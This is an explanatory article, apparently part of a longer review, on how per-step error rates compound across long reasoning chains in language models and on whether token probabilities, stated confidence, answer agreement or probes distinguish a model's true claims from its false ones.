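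An invalid inference can also lead to a true conclusion. A model might be asked to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². It finds that the formula works in the first five cases and concludes that it holds for every n. The conclusion is true, but five examples don't prove it. By the same reasoning, the model could claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, which is true for every whole number from 0 to 39 but false for 40, where the result is 41 × 41. A grader who checked only the conclusion would accept the first argument and might not notice that the method is unsound.

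Chains of thought that seem correct also sometimes end in wrong answers, according to research by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*. The article reports his finding that a model's chain of thought doesn't always match what the model does. If a model can reach its answer by a route other than the one it writes down, a right answer is even weaker evidence that the written steps are true.

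### Readers who use the steps

Whether these errors matter depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only needs to name a party in a quiz can rely on a correct final answer, even if the model attributes *Candida* to Wilde instead of Shaw. A student who also copies the author's name into an essay will repeat the mistake.

The harm can be greater when a reader applies an intermediate claim to another case. In England, a person normally has six years from a breach of contract to sue. Suppose a lawyer asks a model about a client whose contract was breached ten years ago and who found out a year later. The model wrongly writes that the six years run from the day the client found out, and concludes that it is too late to sue. The conclusion is right, because more than six years have passed since either date.

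The lawyer's next client suffered a breach seven years ago and discovered it two years ago. If the lawyer relies on the model's rule, this client will seem to have four years left to sue, but the time limit has already passed.

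## What happens to accuracy as chains grow longer?

If a model has the same chance of error at every step and every step is necessary, doubling the length of a chain squares its chance of success. A model that solves 80 percent of ten-step problems should solve 64 percent of 20-step problems and 41 percent of 40-step problems. Researchers have tested models on problems of different lengths, and some experiments fit this pattern. In others, accuracy falls faster or more slowly than it would with a constant error rate, often because some steps or problems are much harder than others.

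### Puzzles with a set number of steps

In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested five models on three kinds of puzzle that take from 5 to 50 steps. In one, the model tracks the values of seven variables through a list of operations. In another, it rotates and shifts the contents of a three-by-three grid. In the third, it works out who is allied with whom among ten agents, where each new alliance or rivalry can imply others. Each model was given 40 puzzles of each kind at each length. The researchers did not test reasoning models.

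For each model and kind of puzzle, they estimated the per-step accuracy that best fits the results. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimate was 98.7 percent on the variables and 92.9 percent on the grid. The table compares the model's actual scores with the scores these rates predict.

| Steps | Variables, solved | Variables, predicted | Grid, solved | Grid, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 94% | 58% | 69% |
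| 10 | 90% | 88% | 25% | 48% |
| 20 | 68% | 77% | 8% | 23% |
| 30 | 58% | 68% | 10% | 11% |
| 40 | 58% | 59% | 8% | 5% |
| 50 | 55% | 52% | 10% | 3% |

With 40 puzzles per length, the margin of error is up to 16 points, so a constant rate fits the variable puzzles well. It fits the grid puzzles badly because Claude's accuracy on them fell quickly and then levelled off. Claude solved far fewer ten-step grid puzzles than the constant rate predicts, but it solved 19 of the 160 puzzles with 35 to 50 steps, compared with a prediction of about 8.

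Models sometimes reach the correct answer despite an error in their working, which may explain part of the levelling off. Chapra and colleagues compared each written step with the correct one and found errors behind 21 percent of Claude's correct answers on the grid puzzles and 56 percent on the alliance puzzles. The share across all models and puzzles was 14.5 percent.

DeepSeek's results on the variable puzzles depart further from the formula. It solved 38 percent of the five-step puzzles and 53 percent of the 20-step ones, while its fitted rate predicts 79 and 40 percent. Length can't explain why it failed so many short puzzles. Chapra and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a constant rate fits all three kinds of puzzle.

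Even where the formula works, a model's per-step accuracy on one task is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. At Claude's fitted rates, its chance of success falls to half after about 53 steps on the variables task, 9 on the grid task and 5 on the alliances task, where its per-step accuracy was 86.3 percent.

### Abrupt collapses in algebra

Accuracy can also drop much more suddenly than it would at a constant error rate per step. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older models on calculations of one to twelve steps, in which each step adds a small number to the running result, subtracts it or multiplies by it. GPT-4o Mini solved every problem of up to four steps and none of the longer ones. Most of the other models also solved every problem of up to four steps, then got worse. Only Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3 solved any nine-step problems, and no model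 solved any problem of ten or more steps.

Patil and colleagues attribute the collapse to compounding errors, using a 5 percent error rate per step as an example. But a model with that error rate would still solve 54 percent of the twelve-step problems.

It is unclear how many problems these scores are based on. Patil and colleagues report 50 at each length, but some models scored 25 percent at a given length, which is impossible with 50 problems. Elsewhere they mention 50 problems for each type of difficulty they tested. That would be about four problems at each of the twelve lengths, and 25 percent would be one out of four.

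Chance probably doesn't explain GPT-4o Mini's results, even with so few problems. Four problems at each length from one to four steps contain 40 steps in total. A model with 98.3 percent accuracy per step would have about a 50 percent chance of getting all 40 right. The same model would fail all four five-step problems only about once in 21,000 attempts.

The steps probably became harder. Repeated multiplication makes the running result larger, and the problems allowed results of up to 500,000. Multiplying 8 by 3 and multiplying 84,716 by 3 each count as one step, but a model is more likely to get the larger product wrong.

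### The largest problem solved without error

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) measures how difficulty grows with size by testing every problem up to a given size. A model's zero-error horizon is the largest size up to which it makes no mistakes. Told to reply with only the answer, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of whole numbers up to 126, or 15,876 products. It got 127 × 82 wrong, answering 10,314 instead of 10,414.

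On other tasks, the model failed on surprisingly short inputs. When asked whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones, it was right for every string of up to four digits but wrong for 11000. It also judged an 11-character string of parentheses to be balanced, although a balanced string must have an even number of characters.

The model made these errors without writing out any working, so they are not errors in long reasoning chains. But Sato reports that in January 2026, GPT-5.2 Thinking often misjudged a similar string of parentheses in the chat interface even after reasoning about it.

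In his tests of older open models, Qwen2.5-32B got 98.6 percent of the products up to 99 × 99 right, and its errors were mostly on larger numbers. It got all 1,089 products up to 33 × 33 right, which would have had about a one in five million chance of happening if its errors had been spread at random. The 98.6 percent rate would therefore be too pessimistic for a chain of small multiplications and too optimistic for a chain of large ones.

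A zero-error horizon is less stable than an average because a single mistake ends it. Qwen2.5-72B and the smaller model both had 98.6 percent accuracy, but their horizons were 42 and 33. With a differently worded prompt, the larger model's horizon fell to 40 and the smaller model's rose to 46.

### Carrying out a known plan

A model can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan, lacked a fact or slipped while carrying out a good plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task in which only slips are possible, because the model is given both the facts and the plan. The facts were in a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. The plan was a list of these words, which the model received one per turn. Each turn, it had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.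 If "apple" stands for 37 and "chair" for −12, the correct totals after those two words are 37 and 25.

Sinha and colleagues first tested models of up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), instructing them to answer without any working. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn. The first turn is unusually easy because it only requires adding a number to zero, so measuring that turn alone would greatly overestimate how many turns a model can complete without a mistake.

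In later turns, the models' input also included their own earlier answers. To test whether mistakes in those answers lowered later accuracy, the researchers replaced them with answers containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so the length of the conversation alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect in that case, but their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

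Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It may happen because the model has learned to predict likely text, and a text already full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

Self-conditioning begins only after a mistake, so it can't make flawless runs rarer. The smaller models' short runs must have other causes, such as the growing conversation and the harder sums.

Earlier mistakes did not make reasoning models less accurate. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards models for succeeding at the task rather than for producing likely text, and these models work out each turn afresh, without seeing their earlier reasoning. Removing the earlier turns also helped ordinary models, which supports the second explanation. Telling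 models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

The researchers then gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. The last column of the table gives the error rate per step that would produce this result if errors were independent and never corrected.

| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate per step |
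|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 0.010% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 0.19% |

All of these models could reason before answering. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps without reasoning first, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100.

The implied rates count only errors that reach the final total, since a model can catch a slip in its working. Even so, GPT-5's implied rate is about a hundredth of 1.1 percent, the lower of the two error rates OpenAI published for gpt-5-thinking's factual claims in ChatGPT. Nobody could have predicted a run of 2,000 correct additions from the model's accuracy on facts.

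Sinha and colleagues also derive a formula for the number of steps H that a model can complete with a chance of success s, if its accuracy per step is a constant p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising accuracy from 98 to 99 percent per step increases the length of chain that a model has an even chance of completing from 34 steps to 69. The model can therefore complete tasks twice as long, even though such a small gain in a benchmark score may look like a sign that progress is ending.

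### Problems without a given plan

*LongCoT*, by Motwani, Nichols and colleagues, tests models on 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, in which the model has to work out the steps itself. Each problem has a short statement and a verifiable answer, but solving it takes many interdependent steps and tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. When the test came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8 percent of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1 percent. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

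Motwani and colleagues say that leading models can handle each step on its own, so they attribute the failures to the length of the reasoning. A model with 98 percent accuracy per step would solve only 9.8 percent of problems that need about 115 steps. But we can't tell from such a score whether small errors accumulated or the model chose a bad approach at the start. GPT-5 could make 2,000 additions in a row when it had a plan to follow, so unless the steps in LongCoT are much harder than additions, poor planning probably accounts for many of the failures.

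The length of chain a model can sustain also depends on whether it detects its mistakes. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on chains of tasks with verifiable answers. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered from errors most often. Some smaller models also recovered well but completed only moderately long chains. Recovery and chain length were only partly correlated, so one number can't summarise both. This fits Miranda's model, which has separate rates for making errors and recovering from them.

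### Errors that grow or shrink

When a calculation produces a quantity, an early error can matter a little or a lot. Suppose each step introduces a new error of size ε and multiplies the error it inherits by g. After T steps, the total error is

ε × (1 + g + g² + … + g^(T − 1))

Suppose each step in a chain multiplies the existing error by g and adds a new error ε. If g is 0.8, old errors shrink and the total never exceeds 5ε. If g is 1.2, the total is about 26ε after ten steps and more than 45,000ε after 50. The chain with the smaller g would be far more accurate after 50 steps, even though both add the same new error at every step.

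Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, derived a similar result for language models. In place of g, they used the largest factor by which a model can multiply a small change in one of its inputs. They also trained small models to carry out procedures such as finding the shortest path through a network, and measured their errors over one to six steps. The models made larger errors when they relied on their own earlier steps than when they received the correct ones, and this gap grew rapidly with the number of steps.

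To make the models less sensitive to earlier errors, Li and colleagues trained them on shortened chains and rounded their internal numbers to lower precision during training. This made the measure of error growth three to eight times smaller than with other methods. Accuracy improved less, by an average of 3.5 percent over seven tasks and 8.2 percent on longer inputs.

One reason for the difference may be that the theory gives a worst case. For two of the three families of models, the theoretical limit on the gap was at least 100,000 times larger than the gap itself. The theory also assumes small errors in a continuous quantity, so Li and colleagues represent words as points in space. False claims often don't fit that assumption. Attributing *Candida* to Oscar Wilde instead of Bernard Shaw may make no difference to the answer or make it entirely wrong, rather than introduce a small error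 that later steps gradually enlarge.

### Why long chains look worse than they are

In the puzzle and arithmetic experiments, the researchers chose the length. In ordinary use, the reasoning model sets the length, and it tends to reason longer about harder problems. Its long chains will therefore end in wrong answers more often than its short ones, even if the extra reasoning does no harm.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) explains this selection effect with an example. Suppose four chains are running and three currently have the right answer. If two of those three finish, only one of the two chains still running has the right answer. Accuracy among running chains has fallen from 75 to 50 percent, although no chain has changed its answer.

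They separated this effect from real changes in the answers by interrupting small reasoning models every 512 tokens as they solved math problems. At each interruption, a copy of the chain had to answer immediately while the original continued. The change in accuracy among running chains is then the sum of two parts:

total change = change in the answers of chains that keep running + effect of other chains finishing

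Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the chains still running fell by 8.3 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The chains that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but the chains that stopped were mostly correct, and losing them lowered the average by 16.8 points. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the chains that kept running improved by 20.0 points, but losing the others lowered the average by 24.4, so accuracy fell by 4.4 points overall.

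The same two effects appeared in four other models. The evidence is weaker for very long chains. In a run that allowed up to 16,384 tokens, the chains that kept going improved by 7.9 points, but the 95 percent interval is −4.4 to 21.8, so the improvement may be due to chance. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all the problems were mathematical.

Further reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points in the reasoning at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer, and continued the reasoning four times from each. On average, 3.6 percent of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. All four continuations kept the right answer in 348 cases, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. A perfect rule for when to stop, which would require knowing the right answers, would have raised accuracy by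 only 1.8 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Zhou and colleagues also tested recovery directly. At 90 points where the model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying, falsely, that there was a mistake and giving a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right 32 percent of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it was right 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.4 percent without the false correction. This task was easier than repairing a mistake the model had made itself, because the reasoning that had led to the right answer was still there to consult.

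### Tasks measured by human time

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 percent horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time.

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that a model has a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. This applies the product formula to minutes instead of steps, and it would give the model's success rate a half-life. A model that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

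The proposal makes a prediction that we can test without knowing the failure rate. In the formula for H, the accuracy p cancels out when we divide one horizon by another:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. With a constant failure rate, its 80 percent horizon would have been about 93 minutes, but it was 27 minutes, only 0.09 times the 50 percent horizon. The model failed much more often at short tasks, and less often at long ones, than it would have with a constant rate.

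A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce this result even if each task has a constant failure rate. Suppose the model's success rate has a half-life of 20 minutes on 30 percent of tasks and 10 hours on the other 70 percent, and that both kinds are equally common at every length. The success rate on tasks of t minutes is then

0.3 × 2^(−t/20) + 0.7 × 2^(−t/600)

The mixture gives an 80 percent horizon of about 26 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 51 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. The table compares it with a constant rate that has the same 50 percent horizon.

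| Length of task | Success with a constant rate | Success with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 69% |
| 4 hours 51 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 24% | 35% |
| 20 hours | 6% | 18% |

At 10 minutes, most of the failures are on the hard tasks. By 4 hours 51 minutes, the model fails at almost all of the hard tasks, so its overall success rate declines only as fast as its success rate on the easy ones. The clustered errors in ChatGPT-style responses had the same effect on the chance of an error-free text.

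The match doesn't prove that the mixture is the right explanation. A model could also be more likely to fail near the start of a task than later on, perhaps because it misunderstands the instructions. METR also estimates both horizons from a curve fitted to results on tasks of many lengths, and the short tasks may differ from the long ones in ways other than length.

Results for newer models show that difficulty varies widely. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) describes a test in which models complete long computer tasks by typing commands. The researchers divided the tasks into six segments and calculated how often a model passes each segment it reaches. The average was 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.74 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Raised to the sixth power, these averages give 46 and 16 percent, and the models passed all six segments in 47 and 16 percent of runs. This match is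 not evidence of a constant rate, because the averages are geometric means, which reproduce the overall result however much the rate varies between segments.

Six models attempted 90 of the tasks, and all six failed the same 29. The best model passed 47 percent overall, another passed 44 percent, and the weakest passed 17 percent. If every task were equally hard and the models failed independently, all six would fail a given task at most 14 percent of the time, even if the other three models were no better than the weakest. That would leave about 13 tasks unsolved instead of 29.

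A single per-step rate can therefore summarise results at the lengths researchers have tested, but it is unreliable for predicting results at other lengths. In the mixture example, someone who saw only the 90 percent success rate on ten-minute tasks and assumed a constant rate would predict 5 percent success at 4 hours 51 minutes, when the actual rate is 50 percent. The same assumption would overestimate GPT-4o Mini's performance on longer algebra problems, because the model scored perfectly up to four steps and failed completely at five.

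## Does a model's confidence tell its true claims from its false ones?

At 98 percent accuracy, about 20 in a thousand claims are false. A model's confidence can help a reader find them only if it tends to be lower for false claims than for true ones. Whether it is lower depends a good deal on how researchers obtain it.

### Four sources of confidence

Suppose a user asks what year the Chrysler Building became taller than the Eiffel Tower, and a model answers "1930". The table shows four ways to get the model's confidence in that answer, with invented results.

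| Source | Method | Confidence in "1930" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read the probability the model computed for "1930" | 91% |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be right | 95% |
| Agreement | Ask the question ten times and count the matching answers | 80% |
| Probe | Estimate the chance from the model's internal numbers | 72% |

Token probabilities are easiest to use on multiple-choice tests, where the model answers with one letter and a program rescales the probabilities of the available letters to add up to 100 percent. For a longer answer, a program can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, but the product soon becomes meaningless because it shrinks as the answer gets longer. An answer of 200 tokens at 98 percent each gets a confidence below 2 percent, even if everything in it is true. In another method, called P(True), a program shows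 the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the reply "True".

Stated confidence requires no access to the model's probabilities, so it works with any chatbot, but the numbers are often coarse. When Michael and colleagues asked models to guess ages at death, 91 percent of the confidence values from models without long reasoning were multiples of 5 percent, compared with 61 percent for reasoning models. A model that rounds to multiples of 5 percent can't state 98 percent, only 95 percent, which implies 50 false claims per thousand, or 100 percent, which implies none.

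Agreement among repeated answers is informative because the software picks tokens partly at random, so a model may answer the same question differently each time. Ten answers can only give confidence in steps of 10 percentage points, and it takes at least 50 answers to get a confidence of 98 percent. A program also has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

A probe uses a model's activations, the thousands of numbers the model computes at each stage of processing a text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights using questions for which they know whether the model was right, then test the probe on new questions. They need access to the activations, so most such studies use openly available models.

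### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort claims into bins by confidence, such as 80 to 90 percent, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its claims that are true:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

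The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in a claim, c, and its outcome, z, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − z_i)²

Lower is better for both measures.

Discrimination has its own measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted as the confidence required for acceptance is gradually lowered. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The AUROC stays the same if the confidence values are rescaled without changing their order, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out. Chloe, the forecaster who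 says 52 percent before wet days and 51 percent before dry ones, would therefore score 1.

The Eiffel Tower answer had ten claims, of which only the one about the steel frame was false. Suppose the model gives six of the true claims a confidence of 95 percent, and the other three true claims and the false one 70 percent. All of the claims at 95 percent are true, as are three quarters of those at 70 percent, so

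ECE = 0.6 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.70| = 0.05

Brier score = (6 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.30² + 0.70²) / 10 ≈ 0.078

To compute the AUROC, we compare the false claim's confidence with that of each of the nine true claims. Six true claims have higher confidence and three tie. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (6 + 1.5) / 9, or about 0.83.

If the model instead gave all ten claims a confidence of 90 percent, its ECE would improve to 0, but its AUROC would fall to 0.5 because the false claim about the steel frame would have the same confidence as the true claims. Its Brier score would worsen to 0.09, since this score depends on discrimination as well as calibration.

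### A thousand claims at 98 percent

The same thing can happen with a thousand claims, of which 20 are false. The table compares three models that are all perfectly calibrated.

| Confidence the model gives | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% to all 1,000 claims | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.50 |
| 96% to 200 claims (8 false), 98.5% to 800 (12 false) | 0 | 0.0195 | 0.60 |
| 92% to 200 claims (16 false), 99.5% to 800 (4 false) | 0 | 0.0187 | 0.81 |

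The first model's confidence is as uninformative as Ana's rain forecasts, but in the last row, the less confident fifth of the claims contains four fifths of the errors. The ECE is the same in every row, and the Brier score improves by less than 5 percent from the first row to the last, so neither measure is much use for judging discrimination when a model is this accurate. Low confidence is a reason to doubt a claim but not to reject it, because even in the last row, 184 of the 200 less confident claims are true.

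Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) warn in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that real models can produce the pattern in the first row. If a model's confidence values all fall within a narrow range that happens to match its accuracy, its ECE is low even though the values carry no information about individual answers. Rescaling the values can't restore the lost differences between them.

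### Comparing models with different accuracy

A model can also look better calibrated by ECE just because it is more accurate. Suppose two models always give a confidence of 100 percent, and one is right 98 percent of the time and the other 80 percent. Their ECEs are 0.02 and 0.20, although both give every claim the same confidence.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, examined how often this affects comparisons between models. They paired small models with large ones, and models with reasoning switched on with the same models without it, on five sets of questions. The model with the larger lead in accuracy tended to have the larger lead in ECE as well, with a correlation of −0.67 between the two differences. (The correlation is negative because a lower ECE is better.)

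They then repeated each comparison in three ways that control for accuracy. The first used only questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second reweighted one model's right and wrong answers so that its accuracy matched the other's. In the third, both models rated the same candidate answers. Only 28 percent of the 120 rankings by ECE stayed the same under all three corrections. In some settings, a single correction reversed 53 percent of the rankings of small and large models and 65 percent of the rankings with and without reasoning.

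The corrections can penalise a well-calibrated model, so these reversals don't prove that the original rankings were wrong. A model that always gives 98 percent confidence and is right 98 percent of the time has an ECE of 0. To match it to a model with 80 percent accuracy, the weighting method counts each of its wrong answers ten times and each right answer about 0.8 times. This raises its ECE to 0.18, although its confidence matched its accuracy on the questions it answered. AUROC is better for comparing discrimination because it doesn't directly depend on how many answers are right.

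### Token probabilities before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which proposed the P(True) method, found that the probabilities of a model trained only to predict text can be well calibrated. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* showed that calibration worsened with post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.7 on part of MMLU before it was trained on human feedback. That figure must be a percentage, or 0.007 on the scale used here, because an ECE of 0.7 would mean very poor calibration.

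Müller and colleagues repeated OpenAI's test on open models from five developers, using the probabilities of the answer letters on four multiple-choice tests. In most model families, though not Mistral's, post-training led the model to put nearly all of the probability on one letter, so its confidence was close to 100 percent whether it was right or wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE) was considerably higher on arithmetic and expert-level science than on factual recall.

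Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities became concentrated on that option. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 went through several options, and their probabilities remained spread out. Müller and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference, but they could not test this because they had no access to the developers' training methods.

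### Stated confidence

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. The models they tested were overconfident on average, but this varied by test. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where their average accuracy was 58.6 percent. All except the smallest model were consistently underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where the models did very well.

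The models were also too confident that answers supplied by someone else were true. About half of these answers were deliberately false.

Psychologists have long observed this "hard-easy effect" in people. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence changing less with difficulty than accuracy does. For example, a model might be right 98 percent of the time on an easy test and 50 percent on a hard one, while its average stated confidence falls only from 92 to 75 percent. It would be underconfident by 6 points on the easy test and overconfident by 25 on the hard one. A model that is 98 percent accurate on ordinary questions may therefore be underconfident on them.

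The age-at-death test shows how strongly confidence responds to difficulty. If a model gave the same confidence to every question, its overconfidence would grow by about one point for each added point of difficulty. For Claude Haiku 3, it grew by 0.996 points. The average was 0.73 for the six models that don't reason at length and 0.17 for the five reasoning models.

Michael and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between stated confidence and accuracy. Müller and colleagues found no correlation in instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, and only a slight improvement in reasoning models. The results probably differ partly because Müller and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, while Michael and colleagues tested mostly larger commercial ones.

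The methods differ too. Michael and colleagues combined tests of very different difficulty, and a model's confidence can be lower on logic puzzles than on trivia questions without separating its right trivia answers from its wrong ones. Müller and colleagues report a correlation that weights every confidence bin equally, so a bin with a handful of answers counts as much as one with thousands.

### Confidence and commitment

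*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones within each test. Four models without long reasoning answered multiple-choice questions from two tests and rated their confidence. Later, each model was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The models had not been told about this later choice when they rated their confidence.

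Numerical confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers only weakly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68. Ratings on a scale of ten labelled levels did no better, at 0.53 to 0.65. Token probabilities separated them better, at 0.62 to 0.80. Gemma 4 31B gave more than 98 percent of its answers a confidence of 100, which made its numerical ratings useless.

The ratings were much better at predicting whether the model would later keep its answer than whether the answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.16 higher on average across all the tests, including some with four reasoning models. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had earlier also found that stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at identifying right answers but still helped to predict abstention.

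Stated confidence may still measure correctness despite this gap. Suppose a model's stated confidence is its actual estimate of its chance of being right, and it abstains whenever that estimate is below 60 percent. Its confidence would predict every abstention but would predict correctness less well, because some answers with 80 percent confidence would be wrong and some with 40 percent would be right.

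To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder should predict both the model's later decision and whether its answer was correct if it is further evidence about the answer, and neither if it is only noise. In the four models without long reasoning, the remainder of the labelled ratings predicted the later decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). So a high rating partly reflects a readiness by the model to give the answer that is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

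Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in three models and found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. This does not necessarily contradict Kumaran's result on token probabilities, because calibration is different from discrimination and Michael's models had reasoned in writing before answering. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, however good or bad the reasoning was. Those of Kumaran's models that did not reason at length chose a letter directly, so the letter's probability still reflected their uncertainty.

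The same problem probably explains why token probabilities lost their advantage in Kumaran's tests of reasoning models. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC for correctness in four of the seven cases where he could compare the two.

### Reasoning models and introspection

On the age-at-death test, the reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other models. Accuracy explains little of this difference, because both groups were about 53 or 54 percent accurate.

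Mei and colleagues found less encouraging results for four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. On five sets of questions, the models often gave confidence above 85 percent even when they were wrong. They were fairly well calibrated on older, easier tests but poorly on harder ones such as SimpleQA.

The two studies are compatible. Mei and colleagues did not test models without reasoning for comparison, and a reasoning model can be overconfident but still better calibrated than one without reasoning. The tests also differ in how easy it is to tell that a question is hard. Guessing someone's age at death to within one year is obviously hard, but a SimpleQA question about an obscure date looks much like one about a famous date.

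More reasoning had mixed effects on calibration. Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini and averaged the results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percent and reduced the ECE by 5.5 percent. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and the ECE rose much more, as the models became more confident in their wrong answers. This may be because SimpleQA asks for facts that a model either remembers or doesn't, and when it doesn't, more reasoning can supply arguments for a guess but not the missing fact.

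Mei and colleagues also tested whether a model could improve its confidence estimates by introspection. In a new session, they gave the model its earlier reasoning and had it rate its confidence again without changing the answer. In one example, a model had to name the year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra. It reasoned from rough biographical dates and answered 1961 with 75 percent confidence. The right answer was 1969. When asked to find flaws in this reasoning, it identified the date as a guess and lowered its confidence to 20 percent.

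Asking the model to look for flaws usually reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) on the three hardest tests, most of all on SimpleQA. Only asking it to reconsider its uncertainty slightly increased the average error. Introspection improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. Claude started as the best calibrated of the four models, which may have left it less room to improve.

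A lower ECE doesn't show that introspection helped the models identify their errors. If a model is 30 points too confident about every answer, lowering every confidence value by 30 points makes it well calibrated without changing the AUROC. Mei and colleagues report calibration errors but no measure of discrimination, so the improvement could come from lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

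### Agreement among answers

Of the four methods that Müller and colleagues tested on longer answers, only agreement among repeated answers was well calibrated. They collected 685,000 responses to seven sets of questions, from simple arithmetic to expert-level science. For calculations, they measured agreement by comparing the final numbers of ten separate solutions. For multiple-choice questions, the model reasoned ten times about each option and judged whether that option was correct.

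When a model answered the same question repeatedly, the answers it gave more often were more likely to be correct, even on hard tests where the solutions ran to thousands of tokens. Stated confidence and P(True) were mostly high whether or not the answer was correct. Combining the probabilities of individual tokens gave values near zero for long answers.

Agreement may work better because ten separate attempts can reveal when a model has several plausible routes to different answers, while a single solution follows only one. Müller and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

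The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. A model that has wrongly learned that the Eiffel Tower's frame is steel will say so in all ten answers, and agreement will be 100 percent. Müller and colleagues found no sign that such errors were common enough to spoil calibration on their tests. But as a model becomes more accurate, repeated errors could make up a larger share of its remaining errors. If the model always repeated half of the 20 false claims in a thousand, checking agreement could expose at most the other ten.

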